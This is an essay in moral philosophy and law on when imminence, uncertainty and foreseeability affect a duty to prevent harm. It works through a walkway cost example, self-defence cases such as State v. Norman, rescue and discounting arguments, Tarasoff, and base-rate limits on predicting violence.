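Time before a deadline is useful if people can learn something in it. So far the caretaker has known only that the walkway has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone before the building comes down in a year. Suppose he can now order a $500 inspection, which takes a month and will show whether the crack is structural. There is a 10% chance that it is, in which case the walkway has a 1% chance of killing someone during the year. Otherwise the crack is harmless. The overall risk is still 10% of 1%, or 1 in 1,000.

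If the risk is spread evenly over the year, inspecting first has three expected costs:

1. The inspection costs $500.
2. The residents use the walkway for a month while they wait. A year's expected harm is $10,000, so a month's is about $833.
3. There is a 10% chance that the inspector will find a structural crack and the caretaker will need the $8,000 repair, which adds $800.

The total is about $2,133, compared with $8,000 for repairing the walkway now, so the caretaker should inspect first. In nine cases out of ten, he will find that the repair is unnecessary.

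Now suppose that the whole risk falls within the coming month. A festival will fill the walkway with people, and afterwards hardly anyone will use it. By the time the inspector reports, the danger will be over. Waiting then costs $500 for the inspection and $10,000 in expected harm, so the caretaker should pay for the repair at once:

| Choice | Expected cost if the risk is spread over the year | Expected cost if the risk falls within the month |
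|---|---|---|
| repair now | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| inspect first | $2,133 | $10,500 |
| do nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The probability, the severity and the cost of repair are the same in both columns, but the right choice differs because timing affects whether the caretaker can get the information while it is still useful. Immediacy doesn't matter in itself here. If the inspection took an hour instead of a month, inspecting first would cost about $1,300 even with the festival about to start, and he should inspect. With the month-long inspection, the two choices break even when about two-thirds of the year's danger falls within the month. If less of it does, he should inspect first.

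Delay has no value when nobody learns anything from it. If the caretaker waits a month and then has the walkway repaired, he still spends $8,000 and also exposes the residents to $833 of expected harm.

He might even wait until the duty disappears. The repair always costs $8,000, but the danger it would remove shrinks as the demolition approaches. After two and a half months without an inspection or a repair, the remaining expected harm is about $7,917, so the repair is no longer worth its cost. By then the residents have borne more than $2,000 of expected harm that he should have prevented. He no longer has a duty to repair the walkway, but he is still to blame for not repairing it while he did.

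Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value." In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) argued that an irreversible decision gives up this benefit when better information may arrive later. In the walkway case, both acting and waiting risk an irreversible loss, since the caretaker cannot recover the money spent on a needless repair and nobody can bring back a dead resident. The caretaker therefore has to compare the two losses before using irreversibility as a reason to act now or to wait.

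The caretaker is not entitled to do nothing while he waits for the inspector. Suppose a $50 rope around the worst part would remove a tenth of the danger during the month. With the risk spread over the year, the rope would prevent about $83 of expected harm, so he should put it up.

### When someone else may act

When a harm is distant, other people also have time to prevent it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the owner will send builders tomorrow without being asked. If the caretaker pays for the repair tonight, he removes only the danger that would have remained without him. Leaving aside the risk during that single night, that danger amounts to 40% of $10,000, or $4,000, so the repair is no longer worth $8,000.

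He can telephone to find out what the owner will do, or wait a day and see, which adds about $27 of expected harm. If no builders come, he should go back to his original decision about inspecting or repairing. This is another case of waiting for information, except that the information concerns other people. If the festival were tonight, the possibility of help tomorrow would be no reason to wait.

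Assuming that someone else will act is dangerous when everyone does it. If five neighbours could each report a broken gas pipe, and each independently has an 80% chance of leaving it to the others, there is about a 33% chance that nobody reports it. A distant deadline makes this easier to correct, because the neighbours can check later whether anyone has acted. But this works only if they do check, and when a harm is always some way off, they have no particular day on which to do so.

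### Imminence in self-defence

Lawyers have long argued about whether the nearness of a harm matters in itself, mostly in cases where preventing the harm means killing someone. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. An American died in the raid. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the test and argued that the raid had met it.

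In Webster's phrase, an "instant" need suggests that the harm is about to occur, while "no choice of means" suggests that nothing else could prevent it. An attack that is minutes away usually meets both conditions, so the difference matters only when the attack is further off.

Timing mattered in the Supreme Court of North Carolina's *State v. Norman* (1989). Judy Norman's evidence was that her husband had abused her for about twenty years, forced her into prostitution and often threatened to kill her. On 11 June 1985 she told sheriff's deputies that he had been beating her all day. They said they needed a warrant to arrest him, and she replied that he would kill her if she had him arrested. Within an hour she took an overdose. The next day she went to a mental health centre to discuss having him committed for treatment. When she told him about this, he said he would cut her throat before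 anyone could reach him. She also went to the social services office, but he followed her, interrupted the interview and took her home.

That evening he made her lie on the floor while he slept on a bed. She took a pistol from her mother's house and shot him in the back of the head. The trial judge did not let the jury consider self-defence. The jury convicted her of voluntary manslaughter, and she received a six-year sentence.

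An appeal court ordered a new trial because it thought a jury could have regarded the husband's sleep as a brief pause in a continuous attack, and the shooting as Norman's first chance to protect herself. The state's supreme court reversed, holding that people may kill in self-defence only if they reasonably believe that death or great bodily harm is imminent, and that a sleeping man posed no such threat. A psychologist had testified that Norman thought her death was inevitable, but the majority held that inevitable harm at some indefinite time is not imminent harm.

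The majority defended the requirement mainly as a way to ensure that killing is necessary. It keeps deadly force as a last resort and means a court doesn't have to rely on a defendant's predictions. The majority also said that Norman had "ample time and opportunity" to protect herself by other means, and that her husband had never inflicted an injury that came close to threatening her life.

Justice Martin, dissenting, argued that the meaning of "imminent" depends on all the circumstances, not just on measurable time. He compared Norman to a hostage. She had left her husband before and he had brought her back, and her attempts to get help had failed. A jury could therefore have found it reasonable for her to believe that the next attack might kill her and that she could not escape it.

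Most of this disagreement is about when Norman's last chance to protect herself was. If she could have left safely in the morning, she had other chances. If she could defend herself only while her husband slept, her last chance might have been that night, even if he would not have tried to kill her for a month. The majority's claim that she had ample opportunity is hard to accept, because she had spent the previous two days turning to the deputies, a therapist, a mental health centre and the social services office. Its doubts about predicting a fatal attack concern probability and severity rather than timing, and they are more convincing, because a court has little evidence of what a sleeping man will do when he wakes.

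Paul Robinson's *Criminal Law Defenses* (1984) contains an example without those doubts. A kidnapper announces that he will kill his prisoner in a week. He brings food every morning, which gives the prisoner a chance to kill him and escape. If the prisoner had to wait until an attack was imminent, the kidnapper might already be standing over him with a knife, and it would be too late. The death is a week away, but it is likely and grave, and killing the kidnapper may be the only way to prevent it.

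Richard Rosen concluded in *On Self-Defense, Imminence, and Women Who Kill Their Batterers* (1993) that imminence matters only as a sign of necessity, and that the law should follow necessity when the two conflict. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted for states to adopt, is partly consistent with this view. It requires force to be "immediately necessary", which applies the timing requirement to the defence rather than the harm. But the defence must be against force "on the present occasion", which could still exclude an attack expected next week.

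In *Defending Imminence* (2004), Kimberly Ferzan disagreed with Rosen, arguing that self-defence is a response to aggression. A person who will attack next week has not yet done anything that counts as an attack, and may change his mind. If necessity were enough, people could kill others for what they were likely to do. This is a serious reason to want more than a prediction, though it is weaker in the case of the kidnapper, who is already holding his prisoner by force. The argument also depends on what the potential attacker has done so far rather than on how many hours remain before the attack.

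Courts have not settled the matter. Bennett (1989) reports in *Ending the Continuous Reign of Terror* that most courts use an objective standard to judge a defendant's belief that deadly force was needed, which is especially important when the victim was asleep. In *State v. Grant* (1996), another defendant with evidence of battered woman syndrome asked the Supreme Court of North Carolina to overrule its decision in Norman's case from seven years earlier, but the judges saw no reason to do so.

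Maryland's highest court took a different view of imperfect self-defence, a partial defence that reduces murder to voluntary manslaughter. Maryland Appellate Blog's *Clear and Present Danger* (2017) explains that a defendant there can raise it if she actually but unreasonably believed that she was in imminent danger. The court let an abused wife argue it even though she had hired someone to kill her husband, which takes planning. The defence would not have helped Norman, because the jury convicted her only of manslaughter.

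All these rules restrict killing, so they offer little guidance on precautions that hurt nobody. A court has good reason to demand a near and obvious danger before it lets one person shoot another, since a mistaken prediction means a needless death. If the caretaker wrongly predicts a collapse, someone loses $8,000. It is still necessary to distinguish the two clocks wherever a rule uses similar words. Human rights law refers to a "real and immediate risk" to life, for example, and an AI company limited its reports to the police to imminent threats.

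### Emergencies and rescue

Some people would say that emergencies are special even after we account for how certain the harm is, how soon someone must act, and whether others might help. A child who is drowning now seems to have a claim on a passer-by that a child who will go hungry next year does not.

Peter Singer challenged this kind of distinction in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which made the drowning child example famous. He argued that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so, whether the victim is nearby or thousands of miles away, and even if millions of others could also help. On this view, just as a passer-by must save the child even if it ruins his clothes, wealthy people must give much more to famine relief.

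A common reply is that the pond is an emergency and poverty is a lasting condition. This difference affects the rescuer's burden, because few people come across a drowning child even once. If a man passed ten drowning children on every walk to work, saving them would take over his life, and he might reasonably ask how much more he had to do. But the eleventh child would be in just as much danger as the first. The total burden limits the duty to rescue, and in emergencies that burden is usually bearable because emergencies are usually rare.

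Frances Kamm, in *Does Distance Matter Morally to the Duty to Rescue* (2000), objected to comparing a nearby pond with a distant famine because the two differ in many ways besides distance. She tried to compare cases that differ only in distance. Suppose a traveller is the only person who knows that a child is drowning, and she can save him by putting $500 into a machine that operates a rescue device. The pond is beside her in one case and far away in the other. Kamm thought the traveller's duty might be stronger when the child is near.

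Violetta Igneski replied in *Distance, Determinacy and the Duty to Aid* (2001) that distance seems important only because it often goes together with a lack of what she calls moral determinacy. A typical rescue is morally determinate because one person needs help and it is clear what the rescuer has to do. A donor who wants to relieve poverty has to decide whom to help, how, when and how much. On her account, the rescuer has little choice about whether to act, while the donor has some freedom in how to meet a more general duty.

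Both writers discussed distance in space, but Igneski's answer works well for time. The man with the slow poison will not die for ten years, yet his doctor knows exactly who needs help, what to give him and by when. Her duty is as definite as that of someone standing beside the pond. A harm expected next week can be much less definite. An example is a flu outbreak that will kill an unknown number of people in a city with hundreds of ways to spend its health budget.

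Another argument for treating emergencies differently is that institutions can't respond to them in time. Societies deal with predictable needs through taxes, insurance and public services, but only someone already nearby can save a child who will drown in two minutes. Everyone is safer if passers-by accept a duty to help in such cases. This is a good argument for a strong duty of rescue, but it depends on the lack of any other help, so it also applies to a slower danger that no institution is going to deal with. If the owner and the city both refuse to look at the walkway, their refusal doesn't excuse the caretaker from acting, even if the collapse is months away.

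### Identified and statistical victims

Victims of near harms can often be identified, while victims of distant harms are usually known only as numbers in a forecast. The economist Thomas Schelling described the difference in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). Strangers will send money if a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, but few people will care if a hospital system needs a new tax to avoid a slight rise in preventable deaths. The girl is an identified victim, and the patients who would die without the tax are statistical victims.

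Suppose a mining company can spend $10 million either on rescuing one trapped miner or on ventilation expected to save ten miners over the next decade. Many people would rescue the trapped man. They can defend this choice by comparing each person's prospects, because he will almost certainly die without help, while each of his colleagues faces only a small risk. Huemer's example of the soldier and the ten cities shows where this reasoning leads if the most endangered person always comes first. Without the ventilation, ten more miners would be expected to die, even though they would die one at a time and nobody could name them beforehand.

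Whether a victim can be identified is also separate from how soon the harm will occur. The man who swallowed the slow poison is identifiable and has ten years to live. A bomb hidden in a stadium might kill one spectator tonight, and nobody knows which one. If being identifiable strengthened a person's claim, the poisoned man would have that advantage over the spectator, even though the spectator would die much sooner.

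Giving priority to identified victims would be especially damaging in a duty to prevent harm, because precautions usually work best before anyone knows who would be hurt without them. A company that always saved its money for the next trapped miner would never install ventilation, so it would have more accidents and more miners to rescue. There may still be good reasons to rescue a trapped miner, such as the promises the company has made to its workers or the trust they need to go underground. But those reasons would also apply to promises about ventilation.

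### Discounting for time

Governments that compare costs and benefits in different years usually apply a discount rate, which reduces the weight of an effect by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that they should not discount harms merely because they happen later. He thought that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space, though it often goes together with things that do matter. He imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The child's injury is no less serious because she was not alive when the person left the glass there.

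Discounting can also make even enormous catastrophes in the far future look trivial, as Parfit showed using a rate of 5% a year. At that rate, one death next year counts for as much as about 37 billion deaths in 500 years.

He didn't deny that later effects can deserve less weight. He went through several justifications for a discount rate and argued that each supports something more specific:

- Predictions about the distant future are often less reliable. People should then lower the probabilities of the effects they are unsure about, as with the collapse ten years away. Some long-term effects, such as the danger from nuclear waste, are easier to predict than next year's election.
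- Money can earn a return. At 3% a year, someone who will need $8,000 in ten years can set aside about $5,950 today. This is a reason to discount the cost of a later repair. It does not make a later death less bad, though the interest might pay for other precautions if somebody really invests it.
- Later generations may be richer. A dollar would then do less for them than for people today, but a broken leg would hurt them just as much.

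People may also care more about their children than about distant descendants. Andreas Mogensen treats distance in time as a rough sign of distance in kinship, which could justify some partiality towards the near future. This argument is more interesting than the others because it does not depend on uncertainty or wealth. Still, it would permit people to favour only their own families, not everyone who lives sooner, and it could hardly excuse the person who dropped the glass. Nor would it permit a caretaker to favour this year's tenants over next year's, since the caretaker is no more closely related to one group than to the other.

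A modest discount rate doesn't change the result for the original walkway. Even if the collapse came at the end of the year, a 3% rate would only reduce the expected harm from $10,000 to about $9,709, which is still more than the repair costs.

But suppose builders are about to seal the cracked section behind a wall, so nobody can repair it after today, and there is a single 1-in-1,000 chance that the crack will kill someone eight years from now. Discounted at 3% a year, the expected harm is about $7,894, which is less than the $8,000 repair cost, so the caretaker may leave the crack alone. Without the discount, he must repair it. The person who might die would lose as much as a victim this year, and waiting will teach the caretaker nothing he can use. If the 1-in-1,000 estimate already allows for everything that might happen in those eight years, it is hard to see what the discount accounts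 for. The caretaker could discount the repair cost if he could pay it later, but he has to pay it today.

### How people judge near and distant harms

Philosophers' examples do not show how much timing affects ordinary judgement. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this, often using a model from Thomas Jones's *Ethical Decision Making by Individuals in Organizations* (1991). Jones proposed that some issues have more "moral intensity" than others, and that people are more likely to notice and act on a moral problem when its intensity is high. Six features make up this intensity:

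- the size of the consequences
- social agreement that the act is wrong
- the probability that the harm will occur
- temporal immediacy, or how soon the consequences will begin
- how close the decision-maker feels to the victims
- how concentrated the harm is on a few people.

Jones gave two reasons for including temporal immediacy. People tend to discount later events, and a longer delay makes it less likely that an act will cause the predicted harm. The second reason overlaps with probability, which is already on his list.

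The evidence that timing affects ethical decisions is mixed. *Moral Intensity* (Kusyk and Schwartz, 2025) reviewed 125 empirical papers and sorted the results by four stages of a decision: noticing a moral issue, judging it, intending to act and acting. Only social agreement and the size of the consequences had a consistent positive association with ethical decision-making. Temporal immediacy (how soon the consequences occur) had a moderate relationship, as did the probability and concentration of the effects. Closeness to the victims had a weak one.

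Some experiments suggest the opposite. Agerström and Björklund's *Moral concerns are greater for temporally distant events* (2009) reports five experiments on how people think about events in the near and distant future. When an event was distant, people judged selfish behaviour to be more immoral, expected to feel guiltier about it and were more willing to commit themselves to helping. The effect was mainly among people with strong moral values. The proposed explanation is that distance makes people think more about their values. But it is easy to promise help far in advance, and people may not do what they say they would.

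*Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that messages about the near consequences of a recommended behaviour were slightly more persuasive than messages about its distant consequences. The correlation was 0.066 across 97 effects and 6,808 participants. If half of all the participants were persuaded, that would mean roughly 53% of those who read about near consequences and 47% of those who read about distant ones. The correlation was 0.10 for how risky people thought something was (14 effects, 977 participants) and 0.07 for what they intended to do (40 effects, 5,888 participants). There was no such effect on attitudes.

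These results are compatible, because a person might condemn selfishness more strongly when it is far off and still find it a little easier to act when the consequences are close. None of them supports a large effect of timing on what people do, and the persuasion studies were not specifically about moral duties.

They also leave open whether people respond to the date of a harm itself or to what the date suggests about its probability and the time left to prevent it. Someone who reads that a harm will happen next week may assume that it is more likely than a harm ten years away and that there is less time to stop it. An experiment could separate these factors by telling every participant that the probability is the same and that today is the last chance to act, and then changing only the date of the harm. If people still gave priority to the nearer harm, that would be evidence that they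 care about immediacy in itself, but not that they are right to do so.

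## What the agent knew or should have foreseen

So far, the caretaker has known that his walkway has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone. Few people know a risk this precisely, and a real caretaker might have a bad estimate or no idea that the danger exists. Anyone who sets a probability threshold therefore has to specify whether it applies to the true probability, the one the person believes, or the one the evidence supports.

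### Jackson's three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson devised the standard example in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through it with numbers. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

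If Jill's duty depends on the facts, she ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure, but she has no way to tell which that is. If it depends instead on her evidence, she can compare the drugs' expected values. If a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and John's death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, while drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100), or 0. She should prescribe drug A, even though she is certain that it is not the best drug for him. The example also counts against the rule of doing whatever is most likely to be best, since drug B has an even chance of being best and drug A has none.

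A duty to prevent harm works the same way. Someone who knew all the facts could say whether the walkway will kill someone this year. If the caretaker's duty depended on those facts, the relevant probability would be 1 or 0, and he would learn whether he had a duty only when the year was over.

The caretaker could easily follow a duty based on his own beliefs, but then careless people would have fewer duties than careful ones. If he believed for no reason that cracks never matter, he would have no duty to repair anything. The evidence is a better basis because it supports the figure of 1 in 1,000 whatever he believes about cracks. His beliefs still affect how much blame he deserves. If he is convinced that the walkway is about to fall and does nothing, he shows contempt for the residents, even if the evidence suggests it is sound.

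### When ignorance excuses

If a caretaker's duty depended only on the evidence he already had, he could escape it by never checking the walkway for cracks. Courts deal with this through constructive knowledge, which means treating a person as knowing whatever he would have known with reasonable care. The Privy Council did this after the fire in Sydney Harbour, when it asked what a properly alert engineer would have known about the oil.

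Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He would have known of the danger if he had kept up with his medical journals. When he treats the baby, he does what seems best on the evidence he has, so his mistake was neglecting his reading earlier. Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame only for that neglect or for the injury as well. Blaming him for the injury makes his guilt depend partly on luck, because many doctors who neglect their reading never hurt anyone.

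In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), Gideon Rosen goes further, arguing that the doctor is to blame for the injury only if he is to blame for his ignorance. If he sincerely thought the journals could wait, that was further ignorance, and we have to look for a still earlier fault. The search ends only at a moment when he knowingly did wrong, and Rosen doubts that we can often be confident of finding one. This is a strong argument for being slow to blame people, but it does not remove the duty to look, and the doctor ought to have read the journals whether or not he realised it.

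The duty to look also needs a limit, which depends on what the caretaker has already found. Suppose that 1 walkway in 200 has a crack like the one in his. Finding such a crack would let him remove $10,000 of expected harm for $8,000, a gain of $2,000. Before he looks, the expected gain from looking is therefore $2,000/200, or $10. This is enough to require a glance as he passes, but not a $500 inspection by an engineer. Once he has seen a crack, the inspection is worth paying for, as the earlier comparison of inspecting and repairing showed.

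But he also needs to know that 1 walkway in 200 has a crack, and finding that out takes time too. He could then ask whether that research is worth doing, and so on without end. The most practical place to stop is with what people in his job ordinarily know, such as that outdoor concrete cracks and stairs wear down. Ignorance then excuses him if he made the usual checks and found nothing, or if his job gave him no reason to check. It doesn't excuse him if he avoided the checks because he feared what he might find.

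### Risks nobody has thought of

Some dangers have not occurred to anyone. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, 2021) distinguishes this unawareness from ordinary uncertainty, in which a person knows what might happen but not whether it will. An expected-value calculation includes only the possibilities somebody has thought of. People may suspect they have missed something without knowing what it is.

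Nobody can have a duty to take precautions aimed at a specific harm that no one could have conceived of. The wharf owners' claim over the Sydney fire failed for a similar reason. But if the caretaker is unaware of a danger that any builder could have told him about, he might be at fault for not asking.

Past surprises give some idea of how much risk a checklist misses. Suppose that a fifth of the expected harm from walkways comes from causes not on any inspector's checklist. If the listed causes account for $8,000 of expected harm at a building, the caretaker should allow about $2,000 for the others. He cannot repair an unknown defect, but he can take precautions that would help with many kinds of trouble, such as keeping a second exit open and asking residents to report strange noises. The allowance has to come from a record of past surprises, because otherwise anyone could create a duty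 by pointing out that some unimagined catastrophe is always possible.

### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

The Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) is a well-known ruling on what people should have foreseen. No trial had taken place, so the court worked from the facts the victim's parents alleged.

Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a University of California at Berkeley hospital. In August 1969 he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two psychiatrists decided that a mental hospital should hold Poddar for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help. Officers detained him, thought he seemed rational and released him when he promised to stay away from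 her.

Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ordered no further steps to detain Poddar. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share an apartment near her home. On 27 October, shortly after her return, Poddar went to her home and killed her.

Her parents sued the university, the therapists and the police, and the trial court dismissed the case. According to *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, the California Supreme Court's first opinion, in 1974, set out a duty to warn people whom a patient foreseeably endangers. In 1976 the court expanded this into a duty to protect them. The duty applies when a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, or should have determined it by the standards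 of the profession. The therapist must then use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning the victim or telling the police.

People in California generally had no legal duty to control someone else's behavior or warn the people it might endanger. The court made an exception for anyone with a special relationship to the dangerous person or the victim, and held that treating a patient creates such a relationship. The police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her. A statute protected the therapists from liability for failing to confine Poddar, but not for failing to warn. The court therefore let Tarasoff's parents amend their complaint and continue their case against the therapists. It did not decide whether the therapists had been negligent.

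The therapists argued that they should have to warn only if they knew who the victim was. The court declined to set a fixed rule. It accepted that it would sometimes be unreasonable to require a therapist to interrogate a patient or investigate, but added that in other cases "a moment's reflection" would reveal the victim's identity. A moment's thought, like the caretaker's glance at the walkway, takes so little effort that ignorance is a poor excuse for anyone who omits it.

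### Mosk and Clark on prediction and confidentiality

The American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and tend to overpredict it. The court replied that, according to the parents, the therapists in this case had predicted it correctly. Other therapists would be held only to the normal skill of their profession, and a wrong prediction would not by itself prove negligence. A year earlier, the same court had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit anyone as a mentally disordered sex offender. It now reasoned that a warning does not take away a patient's liberty, so a therapist can have a duty to warn on much weaker evidence.

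Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had predicted the killing. He wanted to remove the words about what a therapist should have determined, which he thought would lead courts into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". If professional predictions are as unreliable as he believed, a jury has no clear standard for judging a therapist who failed to make one. But his rule would give therapists a reason not to ask questions whose answers might create a duty.

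Justice Clark, in a dissent that one other judge joined, predicted that the ruling would increase violence. He thought some dangerous people would avoid treatment for fear of exposure, others would come but hide their thoughts, and a warning would destroy the trust that makes treatment work. Because many patients make threats and few carry them out, he expected therapists who wanted to avoid lawsuits to warn about, or lock up, many harmless people.

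Clark cited a study of 989 people who were transferred to ordinary mental hospitals after a Supreme Court decision, although psychiatrists had considered them too dangerous for such hospitals. Over the next year, only seven of them did or threatened anything dangerous enough to justify sending them back. The psychiatrists had predicted very badly, but the study is weaker evidence about whether Poddar's danger could be predicted. More than half of the 989 had agreed to stay in hospital, where staff could watch them. The psychiatrists had also been judging how dangerous people were in general, whereas Moore had heard a patient announce a plan to kill a particular woman.

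The majority thought the harm to therapy was speculative. It pointed out that a 1965 California law already denied legal privilege to what patients told their therapists if disclosure was necessary to prevent a danger. Clark had given a plausible account of how warnings could backfire, but neither side had measured the effect.

### Narrower laws and the homicide rate

California's legislature replaced the court's rule in 1985, as *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* explains in its section *Common law versus statute*. Under the statute, a patient's victim cannot sue a therapist for failing to predict or warn of violence unless the patient told the therapist of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The duty now depends on what the patient said rather than what the therapist should have foreseen. Therapists can more easily tell when they have a duty, but the statute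 does not cover obviously dangerous patients who never make a threat.

Mondaq's *Tarasoff, Obsessive Compulsive Disorder and the Duty to Warn* describes California's law as expansive compared with Connecticut's, which requires disclosure only if the risk is imminent and identifiable. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* found that, under the state statutes, a warning always discharges the duty. A therapist could therefore comply by telephoning a victim who could not protect herself, even if another step would have helped more.

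Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested whether laws on a therapist's duty to warn affect homicide rates. States adopted different kinds of laws at different times, and he used a fixed-effects model to compare changes within states, so that permanent differences between states would not distort the result. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. He attributes the increase to some patients going without treatment that would have prevented violence. A polemical blog post by Behar (2010), *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, took its 9% figure from a draft of the same study.

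The published result held up in Edwards's own checks, and it supports Clark's prediction. But the effect could come from something else that changed in the same states at about the same time, such as policing or the drug trade. The effect is also surprisingly large. *Schizophrenia and violence* estimates that up to 10% of homicide offenders may have schizophrenia. If the laws affected only a group responsible for 10% of killings, that group would have to kill 50% more people to raise the total by 5%. The estimate is possible, because the group that sees therapists might be larger than that, but one study of this kind is not enough to establish it.

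### How accurately clinicians can predict violence

Clinicians now have many structured tools for assessing risk. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples totalling 24,847 people from 13 countries. The tools designed to predict violence gave a moderate or high risk rating to 92% of the people who later became violent and to 64% of those who did not. In the typical sample, 41% of those rated moderate or high risk went on to be violent, so an institution would have to detain about two people to prevent one from offending.

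That ratio comes from samples in which violence was common, with a median rate of 32%. Many people would accept it for serious violence, but Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, showed that the number rises quickly when violence is rarer. He considered a tool that detects 73% of the people who will be violent and correctly clears 63% of the rest. The first two rows below are his. The others apply the same error rates to the annual risks that *Schizophrenia and violence* gives for people with schizophrenia.

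| Harm | How common it is | People to detain to prevent one case |
|---|---|---|
| any violence within a year, by people's own account | 17 in 100 | 3.5 |
| assault with a weapon or causing serious injury within six months | 3.6 in 100 | 15 |
| a conviction for violence within a year | 1 in 150 | about 77 |
| a homicide within a year | 1 in 10,000 | about 5,000 |

Killings of strangers are even rarer. One claim is that preventing a single such killing would mean permanently watching or locking up 35,000 high-risk patients with schizophrenia. Thompson (2016) traces this claim to a 2011 paper by Matthew Large and colleagues.

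Better tools help only to a limited extent. Buchanan calculated that detecting a fifth more of the violent patients would reduce the 15 in the second row only to 13. Reducing false alarms helps more, but many would remain. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* reports that a tool called OxMIV correctly identifies 94% of the patients who will not commit a violent crime, yet only 11% of those it flags go on to commit one.

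*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), a more recent review, covers 50 studies of 36 tools and 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. Its main measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who became violent than to one who did not. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the four tools with enough good data on violence achieved 64% to 72%. In the studies that reported errors directly, the tools missed 20% to 67% of violent reoffenders and wrongly flagged 15% to 45% of everyone else.

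Even these figures are uncertain. Ogonah and colleagues considered 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias. Most of the studies also relied on criminal records, which omit unreported violence, so some predictions counted as false alarms may have been correct.

In *Clinical decisions in psychiatry should not be based on risk assessment*, Ryan, Nielssen and colleagues reject the use of risk categories for clinical decisions. Fazel and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the tools are good at identifying low-risk people but should not be the only basis for detaining anyone. The narrower conclusion is more convincing, because a prediction too weak to justify detaining someone may still justify another appointment. These error rates also describe patients in general. A therapist who hears a threat against a named person has further evidence, though that evidence is also limited because,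 as Clark points out, patients rarely carry out their threats.

### Ten attackers among ten million people

Rare harms are hard to predict even with a very accurate detector. Suppose that 10 people in a population of 10 million will each kill someone. A detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the others. It produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
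| will attack | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| will not attack | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 | 9,999,990 |

The detector flags about 10,009 people, of whom 9 are dangerous. The false alarms far outnumber the attackers because the harmless group is a million times larger. People can easily miss this if they confuse the 90% chance that an attacker sets off the detector with the chance that a person who sets it off is an attacker, which is only about 0.09%, or roughly 1 in 1,100.

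Catching every attacker rather than nine in ten would barely improve that figure. If the detector instead flagged only 1 in 10,000 harmless people, about 1 in 112 of the people it flagged would be dangerous.

Still, a flag raises the probability that someone is dangerous about 900-fold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,100. Whoever runs the detector therefore has good evidence that a flagged person deserves more attention than a stranger, but very poor evidence that he will kill anyone.

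### Asking before warning

Under Hand's formula, evidence of this strength requires a precaution only if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If a death counts as a $10 million loss, each flagged person represents about $9,000 of expected harm. Suppose detaining someone costs $100,000, including the loss to the person detained, and warning a possible victim costs $20,000 in fear, damage to the suspect's reputation and interrupted treatment. Both cost more than the expected harm. A conversation costs $50 and also produces new evidence.

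Suppose that the conversation identifies 8 of the 9 attackers and clears 99% of the harmless people. The group then shrinks as follows:

| Stage | People still under suspicion | Attackers among them | Chance that a suspect is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the detector | 10 million | 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| after the detector | about 10,009 | 9 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| after the conversation | about 108 | 8 | about 1 in 14 |

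Each remaining suspect now represents about $740,000 of expected harm, so a warning that costs $20,000 is worth giving even if it reduces that harm by only 3%. Once someone was flagged, the agent had a duty to ask questions, and the answers then created a duty to warn. Closer monitoring or more frequent appointments could come between asking and warning.

The formula would now also support detention if detention prevented most of the attacks, even though about 13 of every 14 people detained would be harmless. Anyone who accepts a constraint against locking up innocent people should object. Detention harms the suspect, so it requires stronger evidence than a precaution that leaves him free. The California court relied on the same difference between commitment and a warning.

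Acting in stages has drawbacks. The conversations with all 10,009 people cost about $500,000, and being questioned as a possible killer is unpleasant. If patients expect every angry remark to lead to questions, they may stop making such remarks to their therapists, which was Clark's fear about warnings. A conversation also adds little if it relies on the same clues that caused the detector's errors. There may also be no time for a conversation if the last chance to protect a victim is about to pass, and the person responsible then has to choose a response based on the evidence already at hand.

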